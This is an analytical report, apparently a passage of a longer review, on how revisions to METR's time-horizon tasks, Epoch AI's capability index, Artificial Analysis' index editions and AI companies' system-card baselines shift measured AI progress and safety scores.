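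METR did not rerun the other 19 models. Some were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. Others were far behind the leading models when released, so they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR ran o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but used the old software.

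### Lower estimates for old models, higher ones for new models

The table gives the horizons of seven models in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
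| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Two of these models show why the trend got steeper. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 749 days after GPT-4 1106. In the old estimates, its horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4 1106's, which is 5.1 doublings, or one every 147 days. In the new estimates, it was 89 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 116 days. The drop in GPT-4 1106's estimated horizon accounts for almost nine tenths of the extra doublings.

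Rerunning the old model was important because, if GPT-4 1106 had been unavailable, METR could only have compared Opus 4.5's new time horizon of 320 minutes with GPT-4's old one of 8.5 minutes. That would have given a doubling time of 143 days, close to the old estimate.

The revision cut the November version of GPT-4's lead over the March version from a 57% longer horizon to a 3% longer one. The old confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so METR's data had never established that the November version was better. The new comparison is also imperfect, because METR ran the March version in Vivaria.

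*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study, suggests why GPT-4's horizon could move so far. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

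GPT-4 1106's old and new horizons, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, are both in that flat range. A small change in its results could have moved its horizon a lot, so the 57% fall need not mean that METR had greatly overestimated its ability. The fall also added slightly more than one doubling to the trend, but models needed only a small improvement in results to achieve it.

The revision had the opposite effect on the most recent step, reducing the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's from 2.1 to 1.5. Mixing old and new estimates could also reverse the order of two models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's old estimate was 173 minutes, longer than GPT-5's old estimate of 138 minutes but shorter than GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes. METR added a new estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after announcing the revision.

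### Why the longer trend stayed at 196 days

The doubling time since 2019 did not change, but this is weak evidence that the revision made no difference. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trend lines use the old ones, and these early points strongly influence the slope. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. A line from there to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 189 days with Opus 4.5's old horizon of 289 minutes, and 187 days with its new horizon of 320 minutes.

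Carrying over the old figures may have caused only a small error. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a collection whose tasks mostly take people more than a minute, so METR would probably have learned little from them about a model that struggled with tasks that take people a few seconds.

The choice of starting date affects METR's estimated doubling time more than the January 2026 revision does. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the revision, reports that METR's estimates of AI progress "have gotten a lot faster." It gives the old doubling time as seven months and current growth as about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days. The seven-month figure covers the period since 2019, and METR left it unchanged. For the period since 2024, METR's old data already showed a doubling every 109 days.

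METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new estimates. The doubling time is about 21% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year. Horizons grow 6.9-fold a year at the new rate, compared with 4.6-fold at the old one.

The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR warns against being too reassured by this, because the interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks. The two trends are also based on somewhat different sets of models.

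### The same tasks in old and new software

METR attributes the changes mostly to the tasks and to chance, and only slightly to the new software. To check, it ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of those models on the new tasks in both. The table gives their horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
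|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not given | not given |

On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was shorter in Inspect than in Vivaria, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was longer. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 30% longer than o3's in Vivaria and more than twice as long in Inspect. However, the intervals around these estimates are wide. For o3, the interval was 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and 39 to 150 in Inspect. For Sonnet 4.5, it was 56 to 247 minutes in Vivaria and 71 to 437 in Inspect.

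Those intervals are too wide for this comparison, because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both runs used the same tasks. So METR also compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference. Sonnet 4.5's apparent gain of 42 minutes may be due to chance.

The results support METR's view for the newer models. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same in both programs. The evidence is less clear for models of GPT-4's generation, which had the most effect on the trend. Changing either the software or the tasks alone cut GPT-4o's horizon from about 9 minutes to 6, and changing both cut it to 5. The software's share of the fall therefore depends on which change is counted first.

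METR kept the March 2023 GPT-4 in the old software and its time horizon still fell by 35%, so the new software can't have caused that fall.

### The case for the new suite

METR considers the new suite an improvement despite the shift in the trend. It has fewer faulty tasks and more than twice as many long ones, which makes estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon before the revision and 2.3 times afterwards.

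But METR also acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a "slightly different distribution of difficulty" and so measure a slightly different trend. The figures of 165 and 131 days therefore each describe progress on a particular set of software tasks, and neither is simply the correct rate of AI progress.

The old suite needed more tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, points out that leading models' horizons were between one and four hours during 2025, a range with only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Solving one or two of them could have noticeably lengthened its horizon.

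A commenter on the essay put the overall success rates at about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the success rate rose 9 percentage points and the horizon tripled, so each point added about 13% to the horizon on average.

The essay also argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees exponential growth. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, because task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. The essay's author agreed that the trend would probably hold with a different curve.

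The more serious objection is that late entries could have been trained on tasks like METR's. HCAST's documentation describes the topic of each task, so a company could hire contractors to write similar tasks and train on those. The topics also match what AI companies want their models to do, which gives companies a commercial reason to train for such work anyway. Horizons could therefore rise faster on METR's tasks than on other work even if no one tries to game the test. A larger suite of the same type doesn't solve this problem.

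In a later analysis, METR counted 34 of the 228 tasks as fully public, meaning anyone can read their questions and solutions. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of AI research problems.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on this type of optimisation problem in other tests. METR therefore suspects that the drop of almost five hours from removing a handful of problems mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

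### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made recent models look better. The calculation is supposed to find the values of *h* and *β* that best match a model's results, but METR's version had also subtracted a penalty of *β*², which discouraged steep curves.

The penalty made the curve too shallow. A curve that is too shallow stays above 50% for longer when the model is strong, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of recent models. It tended to shorten those of weak models. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, and the correction reduced this to about 12 hours.

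The mistake had therefore made progress look faster, and it was present in both the 165-day and the 131-day estimates. Its effect on the trend was probably modest. If the correction had cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4 1106 unchanged, the doubling time calculated from those two models would have risen from 116 to 122 days.

Other reasonable choices of curve also affect the strongest models' horizons. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. The shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, where there is little data to correct it. Across the alternative curves METR tried, recent models' horizons fell by up to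 35%.

The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of its estimated times were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which would lengthen the horizons of the best models. One method of adjusting for this would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR considers the result very uncertain.

Errors of this type affect the trend less if they change all horizons in the same proportion. For example, doubling every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), an outside analysis, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or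 lower them by a factor of 2.3.

That analysis varied the human times, whereas METR's January revision also changed the tasks. The revision shifted the time horizons of old and new models in opposite directions, which changed the trend. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people. This bias could change the doubling time, but it can't be tested with the available data.

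### Horizons above 16 hours

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, states that the new, expanded suite was already close to saturation and that METR would have to design longer tasks. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of where the strongest models begin to fail.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, but still concludes that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was much too conservative. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable" with the current tasks.

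Forecasts based on the January figures soon pass the suite's 16-hour limit. Opus 4.5's old horizon and the 165-day doubling time give a forecast of about 26 hours for the end of 2026, while the new horizon and the 131-day doubling time give 45 hours. The 19-hour difference comes entirely from the revision, and the suite can't show which forecast is closer because both are above the limit.

### Compute budgets and newer models

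A test with a tight limit on computing power can hide progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models from several generations far more tokens than tests usually allow and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual token limit and the larger one.

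| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

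Newer models often gained more from the extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while their successors generally kept improving. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, though, so an average gain of 11.7 points means little more than one additional problem solved.

Suppose an old model solves 20% of a test with 1 million tokens and 22% with 10 million, while a new model solves 30% and 45%. The new model leads by 10 points at the smaller budget and 23 at the larger. Comparing the new model's 45% with the old model's published 20% gives a lead of 25 points, so the mismatched budgets add only 2. Raising the budget for both models adds 13, but a tester can't know this without rerunning the old model with 10 million tokens.

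Larger budgets can therefore favour newer models even when every model gets the same budget. Making good use of extra computing power is a real ability, so this isn't necessarily unfair. But the gap between two generations can change with the budget, so no single figure describes the progress between them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations across a wide range of matched budgets and reporting the whole curve.

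It is hard to say how much this affects METR's trend. METR sets token and time limits and checks after each run whether the model had enough tokens, which should prevent the worst underestimates. The small gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models can already do most of what they're capable of on software tasks within generous limits. But METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, and all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the study's own hacking challenges.

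### METR's position in late 2026

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

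Exponential improvement continued on some tasks, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI similarly reported that week that its models did worse on real work assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which were easier to do and to check.

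Old and new figures are still easy to confuse. Newsroom America says the original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, which is close to the revised figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. But the main trend METR published in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months.

Any new set of tasks also requires results from old models for comparison, and fewer of those models are still available. METR tested the March 2023 GPT-4 on the January tasks, but OpenAI has since shut down that snapshot.

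Open-ended tasks are also difficult to compare because people have to grade them. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings measure progress only if the staff applied the same standard to both. They could check this by grading old and new designs together without knowing which model wrote them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

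## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI tests can measure only a few years of progress, because early models score close to zero on them and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale that covers a longer period. Each model's score depends partly on other models' results, so it can change even if the model's own answers stay the same.

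### One equation for many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The index rates Google's models, and Google DeepMind funded the paper and has two researchers among its co-authors. Epoch AI publishes the code and says the index is its own independent product.

The method gives each model a single number for its capability, and each test a difficulty and a slope:

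*score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))*, where *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

A model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The test's slope controls how quickly scores rise as models get better. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs and others from leaderboards and companies' reports, which often used different harnesses. Their program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

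### Two models that never took the same test

Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. For simplicity, suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

A scored 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. B scored 88% on the old test, so its capability is 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. B scored only 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 2 units above B's capability, at 4. C scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 4. The equation predicts that A would score about 2% on the new test, although nobody has tested A on it.

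The gap between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose someone retests B on the new test with a better harness and it scores 27% instead of 12%. B is then 1 unit below the new test, so the test's difficulty falls to 3, and C's capability also falls to 3. C loses a quarter of its lead over A even though its answers haven't changed.

A new test can have a similar effect. If B scores 50% on a third test and C scores 73%, that test puts C only 1 unit above B, while the second test puts it 2 units above. A refit, which recalculates all the values, lowers C's capability to between 3 and 4.

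### Anchors and revised scores

Like Chatbot Arena's scores, capabilities and difficulties have no natural zero, because only the differences between them matter. Their units are arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. According to Epoch AI, the public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI may revisit these choices.

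In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index. o3, with a capability of 2.51, scores 146.7. If new results raised GPT-5's capability to 2.69, GPT-5 would still score 150, but o3 would fall to 145.9. Revising a fixed model's capability therefore changes only the scores of models that aren't fixed.

Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together as new results arrive, and warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed. Old values survive in the data tables attached to its dated analyses. Two of these, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from December 2025, and Epoch AI's trend analysis from September 2026, give different scores for the same models:

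| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.9 | 151.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.9 | 82.3 |

GPT-5.2 went from third to first of the three leading models in the table. It was only days old in December, so some of its rise may come from new tests of the model itself. New tests are a less likely explanation for the changes in LLaMA-7B and Cerebras-GPT-13B, which date from early 2023 and few people would still be testing. Epoch AI also included models from before 2023 in the December calculation but not in September's.

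Mixing the two tables can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.2's September score is below Gemini 3 Pro's December score, but GPT-5.2 leads by a quarter of a point in the September table. Neither lead means much, since the margins of error are about 2 points or more in each direction.

The revisions had less effect on the overall trend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the average gain was 10.5 points a year in the December table and 10.0 in the September one.

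The method has also changed. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the index began using each model's best result across all its settings. This could favour newer models, which often have many effort levels and so more chances of a lucky score.

### Weak links between old and new tests

Few models have scores on both old and new tests. Companies stop reporting a test once their models approach 100%, and providers may retire an old model before a new test appears. Any error in the scores of the few models that connect the two periods affects the estimates for every model beyond them.

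The direction of the error depends on its cause. Suppose B's developers had trained it on the old test's type of task, and it would have scored 73% instead of 88% without that training. B's estimated capability would then have been 1, the new test's difficulty 3 and C's capability 3. The training therefore widens the estimated gap between A and C from 3 units to 4, which makes progress look too fast. If the developers had instead trained B for the new test, that test would look too easy and the estimate of C's capability would be too low.

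Faulty questions on an old test also make progress look too slow. If 5% of its official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. The equation puts that model's capability about 3 units above the test's difficulty, however capable the model is. When that model links the old test to a new one, the estimates of the new test's difficulty and of later models' capabilities are too low.

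Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests. Few models do well on these tests yet, and a very hard test and one with a shallow slope can produce the same low scores. For example, a model with a capability of 2 would score 5% both on a test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3 and on a test with a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1. A later model that scores 50% has a capability of 3 in the first case and 5 in the second.

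If the fit produces the second, the latest models look too capable and the trend too steep. The models' results on other tests limit this error, but less so if those results are already close to 100%. As more models do well on the new test, a refit should correct the test's estimated difficulty and lower the scores that depended on it. Revisions have so far moved leading models' scores in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about a point, while Claude Fable 5's rose from the 161 that ProPakistani reported in June 2026 to 162.5 in September.

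New models are also tested mainly on benchmarks where old models score near zero, and those scores reveal little about the old models. On a test of 100 questions with a slope of 1, the difference between one correct answer and two corresponds to 0.7 units of capability, which is more than the leading models gained in an average year, according to the paper. The fit gives little weight to a one-point difference in scores, so an old model's position depends almost entirely on old tests. This makes the estimated distance between generations uncertain, but does not bias it in either direction.

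Guessing biases the index. A weak model scores about 25% on a four-option test by chance, and the equation has no term for guessing, so this score counts as capability. This makes old models look too strong and progress look too slow. Epoch AI's current documentation mentions normalised scores, which should reduce the error if the adjustment removes what a model could get by guessing.

According to a reference page called *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version of the index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly Anthropic's own. Here too, few results connect the two sets, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the public index.

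### The paper's checks

Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the index. They repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of tests. In 95% of runs, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Changing the anchor test made little difference to the estimated capabilities, and straight lines fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. But leaving out tests at random can't show how the estimate would change if the whole collection favoured certain skills.

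The researchers also looked for signs that companies had prepared their models for particular tests. They compared capabilities calculated from tests that any leading company had reported with those calculated from tests that none had reported. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set. The researchers call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth. Random divisions of the tests often produced differences of similar size, so the result is not statistically significant. With only 19 tests, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Reporting a test is also a poor measure of preparing for it, since a company can prepare for a test without publishing the result.

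A single capability number predicts most scores fairly well but misses differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

### Whether progress accelerated in 2024

Three analyses of this scale found that progress roughly doubled in speed. The table converts the paper's figures into index points.

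| Analysis | Slower rate (points a year) | Faster rate (points a year) | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6 | 14 | Reasoning models, from September 2024 |

The paper's evidence is weak on its own. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress was steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The method counts an acceleration only if the rate of progress at least doubles, and in the real data the rate increased by a factor of 1.95, just below that threshold.

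Epoch AI's December analysis compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines fitted better, even after a penalty for their extra complexity, and did so in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets. The size of the increase in slope was still uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

Both of these analyses put the break about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. In its analysis of the September 2026 data, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other. A method that requires the lines before and after a break to meet can't show such a jump, so the jump may have appeared as an earlier break.

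Epoch AI's most careful study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted results up to six months later. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three measures (the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score). Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

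The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so supply feedback for training. The acceleration in these fields is well supported, but progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

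### Leading scores in late 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra later roughly tied the new record. In September, Epoch AI had projected a score of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next leading model. Fable 5.2's score was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend line.

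Part of that lead may come from changes to the scale or the data. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had given GPT-6 Astra 166 points, 3 fewer than the November newsletter did. New test results for the model, a refit, or both could explain the difference. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Lee's 166 gives a gain of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate. Using the newsletter for both scores gives 5 points, or about four months.

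The choice of tests can also decide which model leads. Lee's overall scores were 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An index with more software tests could have put Fable 5.1 first. Ho and colleagues point out that even splitting one test into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

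The collection keeps growing, from 38 tests in the paper to 41 by June 2026 and more than 50 according to Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data. A wider collection could still miss important differences between models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on these tasks, although the two have almost the same score on the index.

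### Indexes with numbered editions

The testing company Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index by numbered edition. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers its related indexes for particular professions, describes running every test itself and combining the results with set weights. A score of this type is a weighted average of one model's own results:

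*index = w₁ · score₁ + w₂ · score₂ + … + wₙ · scoreₙ*

An old model's score can change when the tests change, but not when a new model is added. Suppose a model averages 65% on ten equally weighted tests, including 95% on one that has become too easy. If the next edition replaces that test with a harder one on which the model scores 45%, its average falls to 60%.

Published figures suggest that a change like this happened in summer 2026. TokenFeed gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, when, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the index had ten tests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by August Claude Opus 5 was in first place with only 61. Fable 5's score must therefore have fallen below 61, unless Artificial Analysis had taken it off the list. In November, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 a leading score of 65 on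 nine tests. A reader who compared the June and November figures would conclude that the best model had barely improved in five months.

Readers can see from edition numbers when two weighted averages shouldn't be compared, whereas two scores from the Epoch index look comparable even if they come from different refits. But the Epoch method can keep an old model on the current scale without retesting it, as long as other models link its tests to the new ones. A weighted average requires a result on every test in the new edition, so if the provider has already retired the model, its last score stays in the old edition.

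## Safety reports and the models actually served

When a leading company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a system card, a report that describes the model and gives its scores on safety tests. Customers and regulators treat those scores as evidence about the service people use. The scores are reliable evidence only if the company tested the model it now serves and the earlier model listed for comparison is the one readers think it is.

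OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states in a single sentence near the start that its figures for earlier live models, such as o3, come from their latest versions, so they "may vary slightly" from the figures OpenAI gave at launch. OpenAI had put almost the same sentence in its card for o3-mini that January.

The difference isn't always slight. In April 2025, OpenAI reported o3's results on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, in that model's own card.

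| SimpleQA | o3 in its own card, April 2025 | o3 in the GPT-5 card, August 2025 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 54% | 55% |
| Wrong | 51% | 46% | 40% |
| No answer | 0% | 0% | 5% |

GPT-5's reasoning model scores 6 points above o3's launch score but only 1 point above o3's later score. The 5-point difference between o3's two scores amounts to about 200 answers, too many to be due to chance. OpenAI does not say whether the model, the settings or the grading changed.

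In this case, the later baseline made GPT-5 look less impressive. It was useful to customers choosing a model that month, but measuring progress since April requires the original o3's score on the August test, which the card does not include.

### Harder tests and lower scores

OpenAI's recent models scored close to 100% on its standard test of requests for forbidden content. The company therefore added its Production Benchmarks to the GPT-5 card. These use longer, harder conversations modelled on real ones, and OpenAI told readers to expect lower scores. It planned to stop publishing results from the old test.

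The scores for o4-mini on threatening hate speech show why they need that warning. In April 2025, 99% of its responses complied with OpenAI's policies on the standard test and 82% on a harder one. In August, 72% complied on the Production Benchmarks. These are three different tests, so the figures are not evidence that o4-mini got worse.

The new benchmarks also tend to favour the newest model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. If an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated, then on a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer overall.

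OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that earlier models score low on its jailbreak tests partly because the prompts were designed to beat them. Half of those prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. That guards against Astra having practiced on the test, but not against the bias from using prompts designed to beat earlier models.

### One row with two baselines

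A table in the GPT-5.1 addendum uses two versions of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, as baselines. One is from 15 August 2025 and the other is from 3 October, when OpenAI updated the model to respond better to people in distress. Each score is the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | Change from August | Change from October |
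|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% | +63.2 | −6.1 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% | +25.7 | −4.1 |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | 68.3% | 85.0% | 97.6% | +29.3 | +12.6 |

On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant is 63 points better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant but 6 points worse than the October version. If OpenAI had followed its usual rule and used only the latest version, readers would have seen only the 6-point decline. The improvement from August to October is also consistent with the reversal in GPT-5's behaviour that *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found through testing outside OpenAI.

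Even when reports name the same model version, the test can change between them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published sixteen days earlier, reported that the August version scored 50.7% on emotional reliance and between 92.6% and 96.7% in each of four StrongReject categories. No average of those four scores can be as low as the later 68.3%, so OpenAI must have changed the test or its grading. Compared with the October scores, GPT-5.1's 97.6% is a gain of a few points instead of 29.

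OpenAI's wording has since become more cautious. OpenAI says in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable unless they also appear in the new table.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The August 2026 survey by Abraham and Bucknall also measures how well outsiders can connect safety reports with the models companies serve. Its Silent Updates Scorecard covers the nine providers and seven hosts that serve models from several companies.

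One rater scored the companies on 29 questions worth up to 37 points, using only public documents and ordinary access to the services. The evidence has more than 270 entries. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree.

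The average was 16.4 points. OpenAI got the most, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere's 22 points were a slightly larger share of what it could have earned than OpenAI's 23, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The totals matter less than a few of the individual answers:

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
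| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested, in a form customers can request | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served system is the tested one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company swapped its model after testing. The researchers also think companies take safety testing seriously, since most publish detailed results.

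GPT-5 is their main example. The system card refers to `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while customers can request `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI does not say in the card which dated snapshot produced the scores. The snapshot has the same date as the card, and OpenAI says that the API gives access to the thinking model, so a reader can make a good guess but cannot verify it. OpenAI also ran its tests for severe risks at a higher verbosity than the API offered, so even the right snapshot might not reproduce those results.

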